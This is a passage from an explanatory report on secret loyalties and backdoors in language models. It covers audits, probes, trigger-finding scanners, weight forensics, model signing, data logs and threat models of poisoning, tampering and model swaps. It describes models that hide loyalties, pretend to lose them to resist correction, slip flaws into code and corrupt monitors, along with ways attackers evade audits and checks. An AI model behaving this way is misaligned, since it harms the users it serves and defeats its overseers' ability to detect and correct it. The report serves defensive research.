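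Auditors who didn't know which politician the models were loyal to found nothing in 150 attempts, even when they knew what triggered the loyalty, though the true success rate could still be about 2%. Auditors who knew everything only had to confirm what they already believed, but still failed most of the time. The same models without the loyalty training produced no false alarms, but only because the researchers reviewed every apparent success by hand. An AI judge had flagged 106 answers across all the models, and 35 of those flags were wrong.

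The researchers also used Petri, an AI agent that improvises whole conversations with the model under audit. Without the politician's name, Petri couldn't tell the loyal models from ordinary ones. With full knowledge, it drew out the behaviour in 40% to 50% of its 20 conversations with each model. But the untrained 1.5-billion-weight model also gave loyal-looking answers to extreme users in 70% of conversations, so an auditor who sees such an answer has to check whether the model would do the same for somebody else. When the researchers tried four other politicians on the 7-billion-weight model, the one it was loyal to stood out on three of Petri's four scoring scales.

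In principle, an auditor could search for an unknown loyalty by making this comparison for every plausible principal under every plausible condition. Testing 200 principals under 50 conditions, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 200,000 conversations. At an assumed dollar per conversation, that would cost $200,000, which a large developer could easily afford, though Lamerton and Roger consider such a search too expensive. The harder problem is that the auditor's list of conditions may not include the one the attacker chose.

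Diluting the poison with ordinary conversation barely weakened the loyalty. The models trained with 12.5%, 6.25% and 3.125% poison misbehaved in 61.5%, 64.5% and 55.5% of the test conversations, respectively. Each model saw about 48,000 poisoned examples, and only the amount of ordinary conversation changed. The result fits the idea that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data, but it doesn't show what fewer poisoned examples would do.

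The diluted models were harder to catch partly because their loyalty was less reliable. Even with full knowledge, Petri triggered it in only 3 of 60 conversations. The loyalty seems to have worked mainly in conversations that resembled the training data, so an attacker couldn't have relied on it either.

A loyalty like this may also leave more poisoned examples for a data filter to find. After 896 examples, a 7-billion-weight model learned to give a fixed response to a fixed phrase every time. With the same training method, the loyalty took the full 60,000 examples to reach about 70%. This supports the conjecture that secret loyalties need more poisoned data than simple backdoors.

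All of these audits used only the model's answers. Auditors who can see inside a model have more evidence, but may still fail. The trading firm Jane Street put backdoors into three copies of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights, and invited the public to find them. Contestants received the complete weights and could query the models' internal activity, according to one entrant's account, *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*. Another, *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, reports that three people worked out the first backdoor completely and nobody fully identified the other two. Although the contestants were not a developer's security team, they knew that each model had a backdoor, which a real auditor would not.

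### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. At a given layer, the model represents the text so far as a vector h. The probe has a vector of its own, w, and computes the score

w · h

If the score passes a threshold, the probe raises an alarm. To find w, researchers can take two sets of prompts that differ in one respect, average the model's internal activity for each set and subtract one average from the other.

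*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises tests of such probes on sleeper agents, the backdoored models that Hubinger and colleagues introduced. The probes detected impending misbehaviour with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen triggered prompt had a more than 99% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Some probes reached this level even though they were built from generic pairs of prompts unrelated to the trigger.

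Someone can build such a probe without knowing the trigger, but the probe reacts only when the trigger is in the input. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, object that an auditor of an unknown model has no prompts that set off its backdoor. This matters less if the developer runs the probe on live traffic, because the attacker then supplies the trigger. But the probe then can't raise an alarm until somebody first uses the backdoor, after the model's release. It is also unclear whether probes would work as well on a model that an attacker has trained to deceive them.

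### Reconstructing the trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner that looks for the trigger itself. It relies on the tendency of poisoned models to memorise the poison, and it has three main steps:

1. Give the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and collect what it writes under 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often reproduce whole poisoned examples, including the trigger.
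2. Find the strings that recur in this output.
3. Put pieces of these strings in front of ordinary prompts and measure how the model reacts.

A real trigger changes both how the model processes the prompt and what it writes. The trigger's tokens attend mostly to one another, while the other tokens in the prompt attend little to them (attention is how much one token affects the processing of another). The output differs sharply from the output without the trigger, and the choice of next word becomes unusually predictable. An even choice among 16 possible next words has an entropy of 4 bits. If the trigger gives one word a probability of 99% and leaves 1% for another, the entropy drops to 0.08 bits.

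The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly, because parts of it often activate the backdoor. In a model with 270 million weights, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner caught 36 of 41 models (88%) with a fixed malicious response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. It also found a working trigger in most but not all of six models that wrote insecure code, a response that varies. The largest model had 14 billion weights. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Even if the true rate were 20%, a test of 13 clean models would have about a 5% chance of producing no false alarms. A site that hosts many thousands of models needs a rate far below 20%.

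Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the scanner needs the model's files, works best on fixed responses and may miss some kinds of backdoor. The scanner also depends on how the backdoor got into the model, because direct weight editing involves no poisoned training examples that the model could repeat. Even training on such examples doesn't always make a model memorize them. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak evidence of memorization in a backdoored model that they had trained.

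Researchers disagree about how much a defender must know in advance. The Microsoft researchers say that their scanner needs no knowledge of the trigger or the bad behaviour. Hughes and colleagues argue that nobody can find a well-made backdoor without knowing what the attacker wanted from it, because any model has countless harmless switches, such as an instruction to answer in Spanish, and a search for inputs that change its behaviour would turn up all of them. The scanner's results don't really refute this. The scanner avoids the problem by looking for switches that the model has memorised and that make its output unusually predictable, but an attacker's backdoor may not have those properties.

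Knowing what a backdoor does isn't enough to find its trigger either. Hughes and colleagues assumed a defender who has the weights and knows that the backdoor switches off refusals. They tried thousands of tokens from the models' vocabularies, and in most models the planted trigger scored highly, but so did many other tokens, because the backdoor had made the models easier to jailbreak in general. Two methods that use gradients to construct a prompt also found jailbreaks, but never the planted trigger.

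The most successful method tested measured curvature, roughly how sharply a token disrupts the model's use of the weights that produce refusals. It recovered the trigger 42% of the time. Any token that switches off a model's refusals is reason enough for a developer not to release it, but an investigator who wants to prove that somebody planted a backdoor needs the trigger itself.

Triggers that depend on meaning, such as a belief that a certain year has come, are even harder to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct such triggers from a known bad behaviour, and succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

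### Comparing the model with a clean one

Haselhorst and colleagues need neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour, but they do need another model that they believe is clean. They fine-tune this reference model on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts until its internal activity closely matches the suspect's. Since those prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, the reference should learn everything except the hidden behaviour. They then run both models on a larger set of prompts and give each prompt x a score:

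score(x) = sum over layers of ‖suspect's activity − reference's activity‖

The double bars mean the length of the difference between the two vectors. A high score indicates that the suspect model does something the reference model never learned.

The researchers tested this on 518 groups of ten prompts. One of their 7-billion-weight models had a backdoor triggered by a particular kind of devotion to Harry Potter. On a version of the score that compares only the direction of the vectors, the triggering prompts averaged 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones. Similar prompts that shouldn't trigger the backdoor averaged 3.7, so even those could give a defender a hint. For a political backdoor that required two conditions at once, the averages were much closer, at 7.0 and 3.7.

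The researchers measured how useful the ranking would be with a score from 0 to 1 that is high when relevant prompts appear near the top. For the ten highest-ranked groups, the score was 0.74 with the Harry Potter backdoor, 0.32 with the political one and 0.34 with a sleeper agent, compared with 0.01 or 0.02 for a random order. The researchers also trained models to keep their internal activity close to that of a clean model, and found that this training couldn't hide a backdoor without weakening it.

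This method doesn't depend on memorised poison, so it might also expose a backdoor edited into the weights, though the researchers tested only trained ones. It ranks prompts for a person to read but doesn't decide whether the model has a backdoor, and it would produce a top ten for a clean model too. The test set also has to contain prompts close to the trigger. The researchers included a few groups of such prompts, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. That is plausible for a political topic but less so for an arbitrary string.

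A frontier developer may struggle to find a suitable reference model. An earlier checkpoint of its own model would be the closest match, but it would share any backdoor that came from the pretraining data.

### What the weight file can reveal

Banerjee and Aarne give direct weight changes a low priority partly because, they argue, these changes leave clear forensic signs. Their examples are pruning, which sets weights to zero, and adding random noise to them. They are right about these two. Anyone can count the zeros, and noise makes the model worse at predicting text, which raises its loss above the value the developer recorded for that checkpoint. But pruning and noise are forms of sabotage, and someone who wants a working backdoor chooses changes that damage the model as little as possible.

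Such changes may not show up in the loss, because the loss is an average over ordinary text. If the trigger occurs once in a billion tokens and the edit adds 20 to the loss there, the average rises by only 0.00000002.

*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) measured how visible direct edits are. Changing about 0.0002% (roughly 5,600) of the 2.8 billion weights in Phi-2, an open model, was enough to produce a fixed response. On eight ordinary prompts, the edited and original models always had the same most likely next token. The average difference between their predictions was about 3,800 times smaller than the difference between two copies of GPT-2 fine-tuned in the same way with different random seeds.

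But Phi-2 was the only one of the six edited models Tanveer checked in this way whose predictions changed so little. In Phi-4-mini, the edit raised perplexity on the same prompts from 33 to almost 10,900, which any routine test would catch. The forensic argument therefore holds for clumsy edits, as well as for pruning and noise, but fails for the most precise edits.

An investigator with a trusted copy of the model can easily find even the most precise edit by subtracting one set of weights from the other. Any nonzero difference is a change. A hash comparison would show that the files differ, but not where. In the edited Phi-2, all the changes were in two matrices, and one row had changed by 226 standard deviations more than the average row.

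A difference doesn't prove that somebody planted a backdoor. Tanveer found rows that stood out by about 105 and 92 standard deviations in two edited models whose backdoors didn't work, and harmless fine-tuning also produced anomalies.

People who download open models usually have no trusted copy to compare them with. If the publisher tampered with the weights before release, the published checksum matches the tampered file. Finding differences between the file and its base model doesn't prove tampering, since honest fine-tuning also changes nearly every weight.

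Tanveer built a scanner that can work without a reference. It tries unusual tokens, looks for odd internal activity and checks the output for dangerous commands. It labelled four of five backdoored files "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious". It also labelled all 17 clean files "suspicious", so it cleared none of them. The "backdoored" label produced no false alarms, but Tanveer had refined the rules on models from the same collection, so this result is probably better than it would be on other models.

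Defenders may be able to read a trigger from the weights without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a statistic that ranks every token in the vocabulary. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. The method failed on models trained to defeat it.

A trusted copy doesn't help if the corruption came through approved training. When a contractor's examples give a model a backdoor, the developer's own master copy contains it, so the hashes match and the cryptographic signature is valid. Comparing checkpoints from before and after post-training shows only that nearly all the weights changed, which also happens in normal training. If someone finds the trigger by other means, an investigator can test old checkpoints from oldest to newest, work out when the backdoor appeared and search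 the data the model was training on at the time.

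## Provenance, signed weights and limits on access

An investigator can trace a backdoor to its source only if the developer has kept old checkpoints and a reliable record of the training data. With these records and controls on who can change data, training runs and weights, the developer can also stop some attacks before a model reaches users.

| Measure | What it can block | Who could still defeat it |
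|---|---|---|
| Signed weights, checked before use | Weight edits and model swaps | Someone who controls the signing key or the check |
| Tamper-evident record of training data | Data that an insider secretly adds or changes | Someone whose poisoned examples enter openly |
| Vetting of sources and staff | Data poisoning | A supplier or employee who passes the vetting |
| Approval by two people | One insider's changes to data, runs or weights | Two insiders working together, or an executive who can override the rule |
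| Audit methods kept from trainers | Rehearsing any attack against the audit | An auditor |
| Limits on deployed agents | Some of the harm from all three routes | Someone who can change the agent's permissions |

### Signing a checkpoint

Signing starts with a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short, fixed-length number called a digest. The widely used SHA-256 produces a 32-byte digest. Changing a single weight changes about half the bits in the digest. To find a different file with the same digest, an attacker would have to try about 2²⁵⁶ files, a number with 78 digits.

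A digest alone offers little protection, because an attacker who can replace the file can often replace the digest stored beside it. *Caleta* (2026), which describes a tool for running models locally, notes that checking a file against an expected digest is only as secure as the way the user obtained that digest. A digital signature deals with this problem. The signer computes the signature from the digest using a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. An attacker without the private key can't produce a valid signature for a different digest.

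A model usually consists of many files. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group, recommends signing them together:

1. When training ends, the developer's system computes a digest for each file. It can split very large files into portions and hash them in parallel.
2. The system lists the digests in a manifest and signs the manifest.
3. Before a server loads the model, it checks who signed the manifest, whether company policy trusts that signer, and whether the signature is valid.
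4. The server recomputes the digests from the files on its own disk. If any of them differs from the manifest, the check fails.

Suppose a two-terabyte model consists of 200 files, and an intruder uses a rank-one edit to change one matrix in one of them. That file's digest no longer matches the manifest. If the intruder corrects the manifest, the signature becomes invalid. If they sign the new manifest with their own key, the check still fails because the server isn't set up to accept that signer. A model swap fails in the same way, but with most or all of the 200 digests wrong. To get past the check, the intruder needs the developer's signing key or control of the software that runs it.

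Keys can leak, so some systems, such as Sigstore, confirm the signer's identity with certificates that soon expire. The Coalition for Secure AI wants developers to sign a model as early as possible, because an insider could alter it between the end of training and publication. It also recommends checking the signature after download and, ideally, again just before the server loads the model into memory.

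Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, found that hashing a model while it downloads adds less than 0.1% to the delivery time, while reading the whole model again after the download adds up to 53%. Another program with access to the same storage could still alter the files after the server checks them, and some servers restart from the stored files without checking them again. Banerjee and Aarne therefore recommend regularly comparing the model in use with a reference hash, ideally through a hardware-protected channel.

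The signature also has to cover everything that affects the model's behaviour. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works when developers sign the weights but not the accompanying templates and configuration files. Signing the whole package and checking it at the time of use stops that attack. Adapters complicate this because a server may combine them with the base model at runtime. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that the check should cover the base model, the adapter and the link between them.

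### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature on a weights file can't show that the training data was free of a contractor's poisoned examples, or that nobody secretly changed the loss function or the rewards. The weights change at every training step, so there is no fixed file to compare them with until the run ends.

Besides a digest, a developer can sign statements about how it made a model, what data it used, and properties such as a test score, according to the Coalition for Secure AI. An investigator who later learns that a dataset was poisoned can use these statements to identify the models trained on it. But a signature proves only who made a statement, so a false statement can still have a valid signature. The coalition's remedy is for users to stop trusting a signer who turns out to have lied.

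The coalition overstates its case when it writes that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability". A company can carelessly train a model on poisoned data and then sign it correctly. The coalition also writes that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious distributor altering a model, but this is true only if users run the file the developer signed.

Many people who run models on their own computers download a quantised copy instead of the original weights. Each weight in the copy is rounded to fewer bits, often about 4 instead of 16, to save memory. Someone other than the original developer usually makes this copy. They can sign it, but their signature doesn't prove that they converted the original weights faithfully.

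An outsider could check the conversion by repeating it and comparing the results bit for bit. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, looked at 198 of the most downloaded collections of such files on Hugging Face, and none recorded enough information to do this. The problem is fixable. When they supplied two missing details for four of the collections, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly. But an exact match shows only that the conversion was done as claimed, and a backdoor in the original weights can carry over to the converted file.

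### Who signs models and who checks

The main open standard for signing models comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full version of OpenSSF's signing software in April 2025. The software works with models of any format and size. According to the Coalition for Secure AI, NVIDIA has signed every model it has published in its NGC Catalog since March 2025.

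A signature protects a model only if the server checks it, and checking has lagged behind signing. Kliukovkin reports that on the usual download path, the serving software fetches a model from storage and runs it without checking its signature unless operators set up the check themselves. Kliukovkin has proposed building the check into KServe, a widely used serving platform, but the proposal was still under review in July 2026.

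Records of where models came from are rarer still. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the descriptions of 1.92 million models on Hugging Face. Only 29.6% named a base model, and 7.1% named a training dataset. Uploaders fill in these labels themselves, without any cryptographic proof.

### A record of the training data

A tamper-evident log makes it hard to change the training data secretly. One way to build one is to link the entries with hashes:

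new entry's digest = hash(previous entry's digest + new record)

Suppose a log has 1,000 entries, one for each block of training data, and an insider later alters entry 400. Its digest changes, and so does every digest after it. Anyone outside the training team who holds a copy of the original final digest can see that the log no longer matches it. Rewriting the whole log doesn't hide the change unless the insider can also alter that copy.

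Banerjee and Aarne want developers to keep training data in storage that nobody can overwrite, and to log every filter and change they apply to it. The log should include the web address and collection time of any text taken from the web. It should also identify the model that wrote any generated text, because subliminal learning can pass hidden traits between closely related models.

Logging the data takes much less storage than logging the training. Digests for 10 billion documents take 320 gigabytes. Banerjee and Aarne also consider saving the weights at every training step, but expect storage to be a major obstacle. For a two-terabyte model and 100,000 steps, the weights alone would fill 200,000 terabytes.

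The log must also be complete, because an insider who controls the software that feeds data into training could add examples without logging them. To catch this, an auditor could repeat part of the run from a saved checkpoint, using the logged data and settings, and compare the resulting weights with those from the original run. This would also expose a secret change to the loss function. But the comparison requires training that gives the same result each time, and the results of large runs usually vary.

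Even then, spot checks would be more likely to miss a small attack. Suppose the developer divides a run into 1,000 segments and repeats ten of them at random, using 1% of the original computation. The checks would have about a 65% chance of catching an insider who tampered with 100 segments, but only a 1% chance if the insider tampered with one, which could easily hold 50 to 100 poisoned post-training examples.

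A log doesn't keep out poison that arrives through normal channels, because the poison gets a valid entry, but it does preserve the evidence. Banerjee suggests running the entire recorded dataset through the finished model and watching for misbehaviour, since the data may contain the trigger. This would take a lot of compute, and the developer might need to know what kind of misbehaviour to look for. It would also miss an inductive backdoor, whose trigger never appears in the training data.

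### Vetting, second approvals and separate teams

Vetting data sources is the most direct defence against poisoned data that arrives openly. In May 2025, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI and their foreign partners published guidance called *AI Data Security*. According to the summary in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025), they advised developers to use only trusted and reliable data sources, record how they obtained and changed the data, and track changes in signed logs that allow additions but no deletions.

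Vetting is practical for a purchased set of 10,000 examples, but hardly for a corpus of billions of web pages. A developer that used only vetted sources would give up much of the text that makes its models capable. Vetting also can't identify a contractor who has a clean record but later takes a bribe. Banerjee and Aarne want closer scrutiny of data from outside suppliers, but say that suppliers still lack good ways to prove its integrity.

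Requiring two people to approve a change makes it harder for one insider to act alone. Banerjee and Aarne recommend this for changes to datasets and data filters and for deploying a new model. At deployment, they also recommend that someone independent confirm that the weights match the approved checkpoint. The same two-person rule could cover changes to training code and settings, which would make fine-tuning tampering harder.

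A second approval helps only if the second person can recognise a problem. A reviewer can see an altered loss function in the code, but fifty poisoned examples among thousands are much harder to spot, especially if each looks harmless. An insider could also recruit the second person, steal their credentials or, as an executive, overrule them. If one AI agent proposes a change and another copy of the same model approves it, a shared backdoor or loyalty could corrupt both decisions.

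The measure also slows work down. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that many of their proposals reduce productivity and that this discourages companies from adopting them. If every small experiment needed approval, staff would be encouraged to look for ways around the rule. A developer could reasonably require approval only for data and code that affect a released model.

Separating the people who train a model from those who audit it stops an attacker from testing backdoored models against the audit in advance. Suppose an audit catches 90% of backdoored models. An attacker who can't run the audit has a 10% chance of getting a model through, but one with a private copy of the audit can keep making models until one passes, which takes ten attempts on average. Forethought therefore suggests that developers may have to restrict knowledge of how their audits and data filters work.

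Banerjee and Aarne warn that dividing up knowledge of the data filters to keep them secret could make the filters worse. They also warn that it gives more power to the few people who understand the whole system, one of whom could weaken a filter without others noticing. To guard against this, a developer can plant examples that a working filter should catch, then investigate if any get through.

### Limits on what an agent can do

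Any of these measures can fail, so it also matters how much damage a corrupted model can do. Limits on a deployed agent work the same way whether the backdoor came from a web page, a fine-tuning run or an edited file.

Least privilege means giving the agent only the access its task requires. An agent that works on a temporary copy of a project can't delete the original, and one that never receives a password can't leak it. A sandbox, an isolated environment for running the agent's commands, can also block connections to unapproved sites. This would stop the backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted from downloading a script from the attacker's server, even if the trigger worked every time.

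These limits make agents less useful. A coding agent without internet access can't look up documentation or install new software, and each exception reopens a possible route for an attacker. An administrator can change the agent's permissions, so those settings need protection too.

The software around the agent can also ask a person to confirm risky commands, but people stop paying attention if it asks too often. Suppose a user sees 200 requests each working day and one in 10,000 is malicious. The user would see a malicious request once every 50 working days on average, among thousands of harmless ones that look much the same. Asking only about a few kinds of command, such as those that delete data or send it elsewhere, would give the user a better chance of noticing a malicious one.

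None of this stops an agent from doing harm through its ordinary work. A corrupted coding agent can, without leaving its sandbox, write a subtle security flaw that does damage later, when somebody uses the program. An AI adviser with a secret loyalty needs no special permissions to give slanted advice. In such cases, someone has to check the work itself.

A second AI model can do some of that checking. Forethought warns, however, that if both models share a backdoor, an attacker could use its trigger to take over the monitoring model as well. Banerjee and Aarne suggest buying models from several developers and having the models check one another. An attacker would then have to corrupt more than one company's model, though a poisoned web page could end up in several companies' training data.

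### What governments and developers have promised

Official documents address the theft of weights more than tampering by insiders. The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), for developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, commits signatories to protect against "unauthorised releases, unauthorised access, and/or model theft". Outsiders usually need unauthorised access to tamper with weights, so the commitment covers part of the problem, but it doesn't mention tampering by people with legitimate access.

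The Code's appendix goes further, calling for background checks on people who might have read or write access to unreleased weights, checks of training data for signs of tampering, and a registry of every place where the weights are stored. However, its list of security measures doesn't include hashing or signing the weights, or requiring two people to approve changes, and it doesn't specify how thoroughly developers should check the data.

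The security commitment ends when a developer makes the weights public. This makes sense for preventing theft but less sense for protecting integrity, because users of an open model still need to know whether they have received the original weights.

In the US, *AI Data Security* covers integrity, including digital signatures and records of where data came from, but it only offers advice about data. The best-known framework for protecting weights, by the research organisation RAND, is about theft, and Banerjee writes that there is no equivalent for integrity. Banerjee and Aarne want NIST to write voluntary standards that cover both. They propose three levels of protection. The lowest would protect against groups of about ten professionals with up to $1 million, and the highest against states that can devote 1,000 people and nearly $1 billion to an attack.

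NVIDIA has made a concrete public commitment by signing the models it distributes. Signing protects customers from later changes but doesn't show how NVIDIA guards its models during development. Staff from Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA helped lead or edit the signing paper from the Coalition for Secure AI, and an Anthropic employee co-chairs the coalition's technical steering committee. The paper recommends good practice but doesn't report whether Google, Microsoft or Anthropic check their own weights before loading them.

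Forethought suspected in January 2026 that frontier developers did not yet reliably prevent someone from swapping a widely used model. Banerjee wouldn't be surprised if developers were moving too fast to make even simple comparisons with saved checkpoints. Both are outsiders' suspicions. A developer could address them by publishing how often its servers check the weights and who can override a failed check.

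## Which route matters most at a frontier developer

An intruder who can reach a developer's weight files has little reason to poison training data unless the servers check which weights they load, in which case poisoning becomes the better option. Much of the disagreement about which route matters most comes from different assumptions about controls like this at the few companies that train the largest models.

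Unlike the victims in most experiments, frontier developers keep their weights and most of their post-training data private. An outsider therefore can't edit the weights, and a fine-tuning customer can alter only a private copy. A complete outsider can influence the model only through the public web and any user conversations and ratings the developer trains on.

Insiders have far more access than outsiders, and they now include AI agents that do much of the research work. Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's note on data poisoning, argues that attacks could be catastrophic once AI systems match human experts at AI research. A secretly loyal model could then tamper with development so that every later model from the company shares its loyalty. Even a loyalty activated by a password could spread. An insider might put the password in the company's code or a system prompt, and each copy of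 the model that read it could pass it on to other copies.

### The case for ranking data poisoning first

Banerjee and Aarne consider data poisoning, in pretraining or post-training, the main way to corrupt a frontier model. Poisoning the web requires no access to the company, though they call it "spray and pray" because the attacker can't control which documents survive filtering. Poisoning post-training data usually requires an insider, who can study the filters and write examples that pass them. They think developers probably vet this data less thoroughly, because companies expect poison from the web but may underestimate the risk from their own staff.

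In an imagined attack set in 2028, Chinese intelligence officers steal the credentials of several engineers at an AI company, work out how its data filters operate, and flood public code repositories with text that gets through them. The company's next coding agent then writes subtle security flaws into American software, and nobody discovers the cause for nine months.

Intruders with that much access might be able to change the post-training data or the weights directly. Poisoning web data should still be harder to detect, because reading a filter's code should leave fewer traces than altering a dataset, and the poison arrives as ordinary web text. Knowing how the filter works also removes one of the main handicaps of poisoning the web as an outsider, but the other remains, since the backdoor still has to survive all of post-training.

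Banerjee and Aarne rank direct weight changes lower because they think such changes are easy to detect, but only crude ones are. A better reason for the low ranking is that someone who can write to the weight file can usually replace the whole model, which gives them more control.

Banerjee and Aarne's category of post-training poisoning also includes attackers with access to the post-training infrastructure, who could copy the method of *Sleeper Agents*. That method is fine-tuning tampering, because the researchers controlled the whole fine-tuning run. Part of the importance that Banerjee and Aarne give to data poisoning therefore belongs to tampering.

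### When a swap is easier

Davidson approaches the question through three levels of protection that a developer might have in place:

| Protection | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can replace a widely used model or its prompt | Yes | Yes | No |
| The developer audits the trained model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The developer keeps a tamper-proof record of all training data | Yes | No | No |

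Under Plan C, which Davidson suspected was the situation in January 2026, the easiest way to get a secretly loyal model into use is probably to swap it in for the model that passed the audit. The attacker can make the replacement loyal by fine-tuning or prompting it.

Under Plan B, the attacker has to corrupt the model during training and get it past the audit. Davidson expects this protection to ultimately be inadequate, partly because a loyalty that only a password activates is hard to find in an audit. Under Plan A, the developer can also filter the recorded data and use it to guide the audit, which gives the developer a strong advantage over the attacker. Davidson thinks developers will more likely than not have reached Plan A by the time these attacks could be catastrophic, because AI will have sped up the necessary engineering. But if superhuman AI arrives within a few years, they are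 more likely to have only Plan B.

Davidson would devote about 55% of further research effort to Plan B, 40% to Plan A and 5% to Plan C. Plan C gets the smallest share even though it has the highest risk of the three, because preventing a swap is a matter of ordinary computer security and better machine-learning methods can't reduce the risk.

The difference between Davidson's ranking and that of Banerjee and Aarne is smaller than it seems, because one security measure can reverse the ranking without changing how well poisoning works. In an example with invented numbers, an intruder already inside a company has an 80% chance of successfully swapping the weights if nothing checks them. Poisoning the post-training data succeeds only if the examples get in (50%), the model learns and keeps the behaviour (60%), and the attack passes the audit (50%), so its overall chance is 15%. The intruder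 should therefore choose the swap, unless the company adds a check that catches 95% of swaps. The swap's chance of success then falls to 4%, and poisoning becomes the better choice.

In an earlier post, Banerjee described a way around such a check, in which the attacker persuades colleagues to adopt an altered model. Banerjee guessed that this would be easier than replacing the stored file of the company's main model. The attacker would combine the hidden behaviour with a real improvement in ability, to give the company a reason to choose the altered model. The company would then sign the altered weights itself. However, this model would have to pass the audit, unlike one swapped in afterwards.

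Davidson wrote in January that auditors could probably catch a secret loyalty in current models by looking only at the models' answers. In a test that Lamerton and Roger published in May, auditors who didn't know whom the models were loyal to found nothing. But the loyalty in that test was narrow, and one that affected every conversation might have been easier to notice.

### Can poisoned data make a model broadly loyal?

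Researchers have repeatedly created narrow backdoors with poisoned data, but nobody has publicly demonstrated a broad loyalty made this way. The LessWrong post on how secret loyalties differ from standard backdoors argues that a broad loyalty is much harder to instil. The attacker chooses both the trigger and the response for an ordinary backdoor, but only a goal for a broad loyalty, so the model has to recognise opportunities, judge the risk of discovery and decide what to do. The post predicts that this will take more poisoned examples. Those examples may also be easier to spot, since they have to convey whom the model should serve and perhaps when it should hide its loyalty.

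A commenter strongly disagreed, arguing that a capable model already has knowledge of the Chinese Communist Party, its goals and how a secret agent would serve it. A prompt could make the model act as the party's agent whenever a code word came up, without extra training. On this view, poisoned data only has to link a signal to a role the model can already play. The commenter cited the experiment in which harmless-looking biographical answers were enough to bring out a Hitler persona.

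The author conceded that models already have the knowledge. But a model that can play a loyal agent on request isn't necessarily disposed to act as one when nobody asks. Expressing a famous person's opinions is also simpler than working out how to advance that person's interests in an unfamiliar situation.

The little evidence available supports the author, since Lamerton and Roger needed far more examples to train in even a narrow loyalty than a fixed response. But they tested a model with 7 billion weights, and the commenter's argument depends on the model's knowledge and skill at playing a role, which are both much greater in frontier models. Banerjee and Aarne likewise argue that the difference between a backdoor and a sophisticated loyalty lies mainly in the model's capability. Poisoned data that produces a simple bias today might produce a scheming agent in a more capable model, though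 even they doubt that poisoned web data is precise enough for this.

Training might also produce the wrong loyalty. Banerjee imagines an attacker who wants a model to favour Kim Jong Un and gets one that supports authoritarian governments in general, which would soon attract attention. Banerjee notes that the loyalties in published experiments have mostly worked as intended, and expects this to remain true as models improve. But those experiments involved sympathies or narrow loyalties, so they are weak evidence about a model that chooses its own actions.

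An attacker who instils a loyalty nine months into a year of training also needs it to survive the remaining three months. Banerjee argues that the attacker would have to teach the model to resist correction too, for example by pretending to have lost the loyalty. Acting at the very end of training avoids this problem, but developers keep updating frontier models after release, so there may be no real end. A broad loyalty therefore suits an attacker who controls a late training run, or who can swap in a finished model, better than one who can only add examples to a dataset.

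### How much of an advantage defenders have

In May 2026, Banerjee argued that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than accidental misalignment, partly because an auditor can test for loyalty to each plausible principal. Banerjee counts roughly 25 high-priority principals, mainly senior officials and the leaders of AI companies. Including technical insiders adds another 500 to 2,000.

The audits by Lamerton and Roger offer some support for this, despite their low success rates. Auditors who knew the politician but not the activating conditions exposed the 7-billion-weight model in 3.3% of attempts. If attempts are independent, 100 of them would have about a 97% chance of exposing the model at least once. Testing each of 2,000 principals this way would take 200,000 attempts, which a large developer could automate. But people would have to review many false alarms, and a loyalty trained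 on diluted poison would be much harder to catch.

Banerjee also expects attackers to have an AI system that works as a researcher inside the company do the technical work. The attacker would have to explain the task to it in ordinary language, so the company could search its chat logs for such requests. That search would not expose someone who trains a replacement model on stolen weights elsewhere. It also may not stop an executive who can bypass monitoring, and Banerjee worries most about attacks by company leaders and states.

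Cross-checks between models from different companies would also help, but Banerjee thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull far ahead, leaving no comparable model. Catching an attacker can also end the threat from that person, whereas fixing one accidentally misaligned model doesn't stop training from producing another. Catching the attacker works better against an employee, whom the company can dismiss and the authorities can prosecute, than against a foreign intelligence service.

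*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny might deal with loyalties that a company discloses, but that secret ones require technical solutions. It cites secret loyalties that researchers have already trained into open-weight models. These show what someone who controls fine-tuning can do, but not what a data poisoner could achieve at a frontier developer. The claim that the threat is addressable is also a forecast, because the paper proposes a research programme rather than a tested defence.

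Much of this is less helpful against a simple backdoor, such as a password that switches off a model's refusals for anyone who knows it. A model with this backdoor favours no particular person or group, so an auditor has no list of names to try. Davidson considers such a backdoor much less worrying than a loyalty to one person or group, but possibly much harder to defend against.

### What human insiders have done

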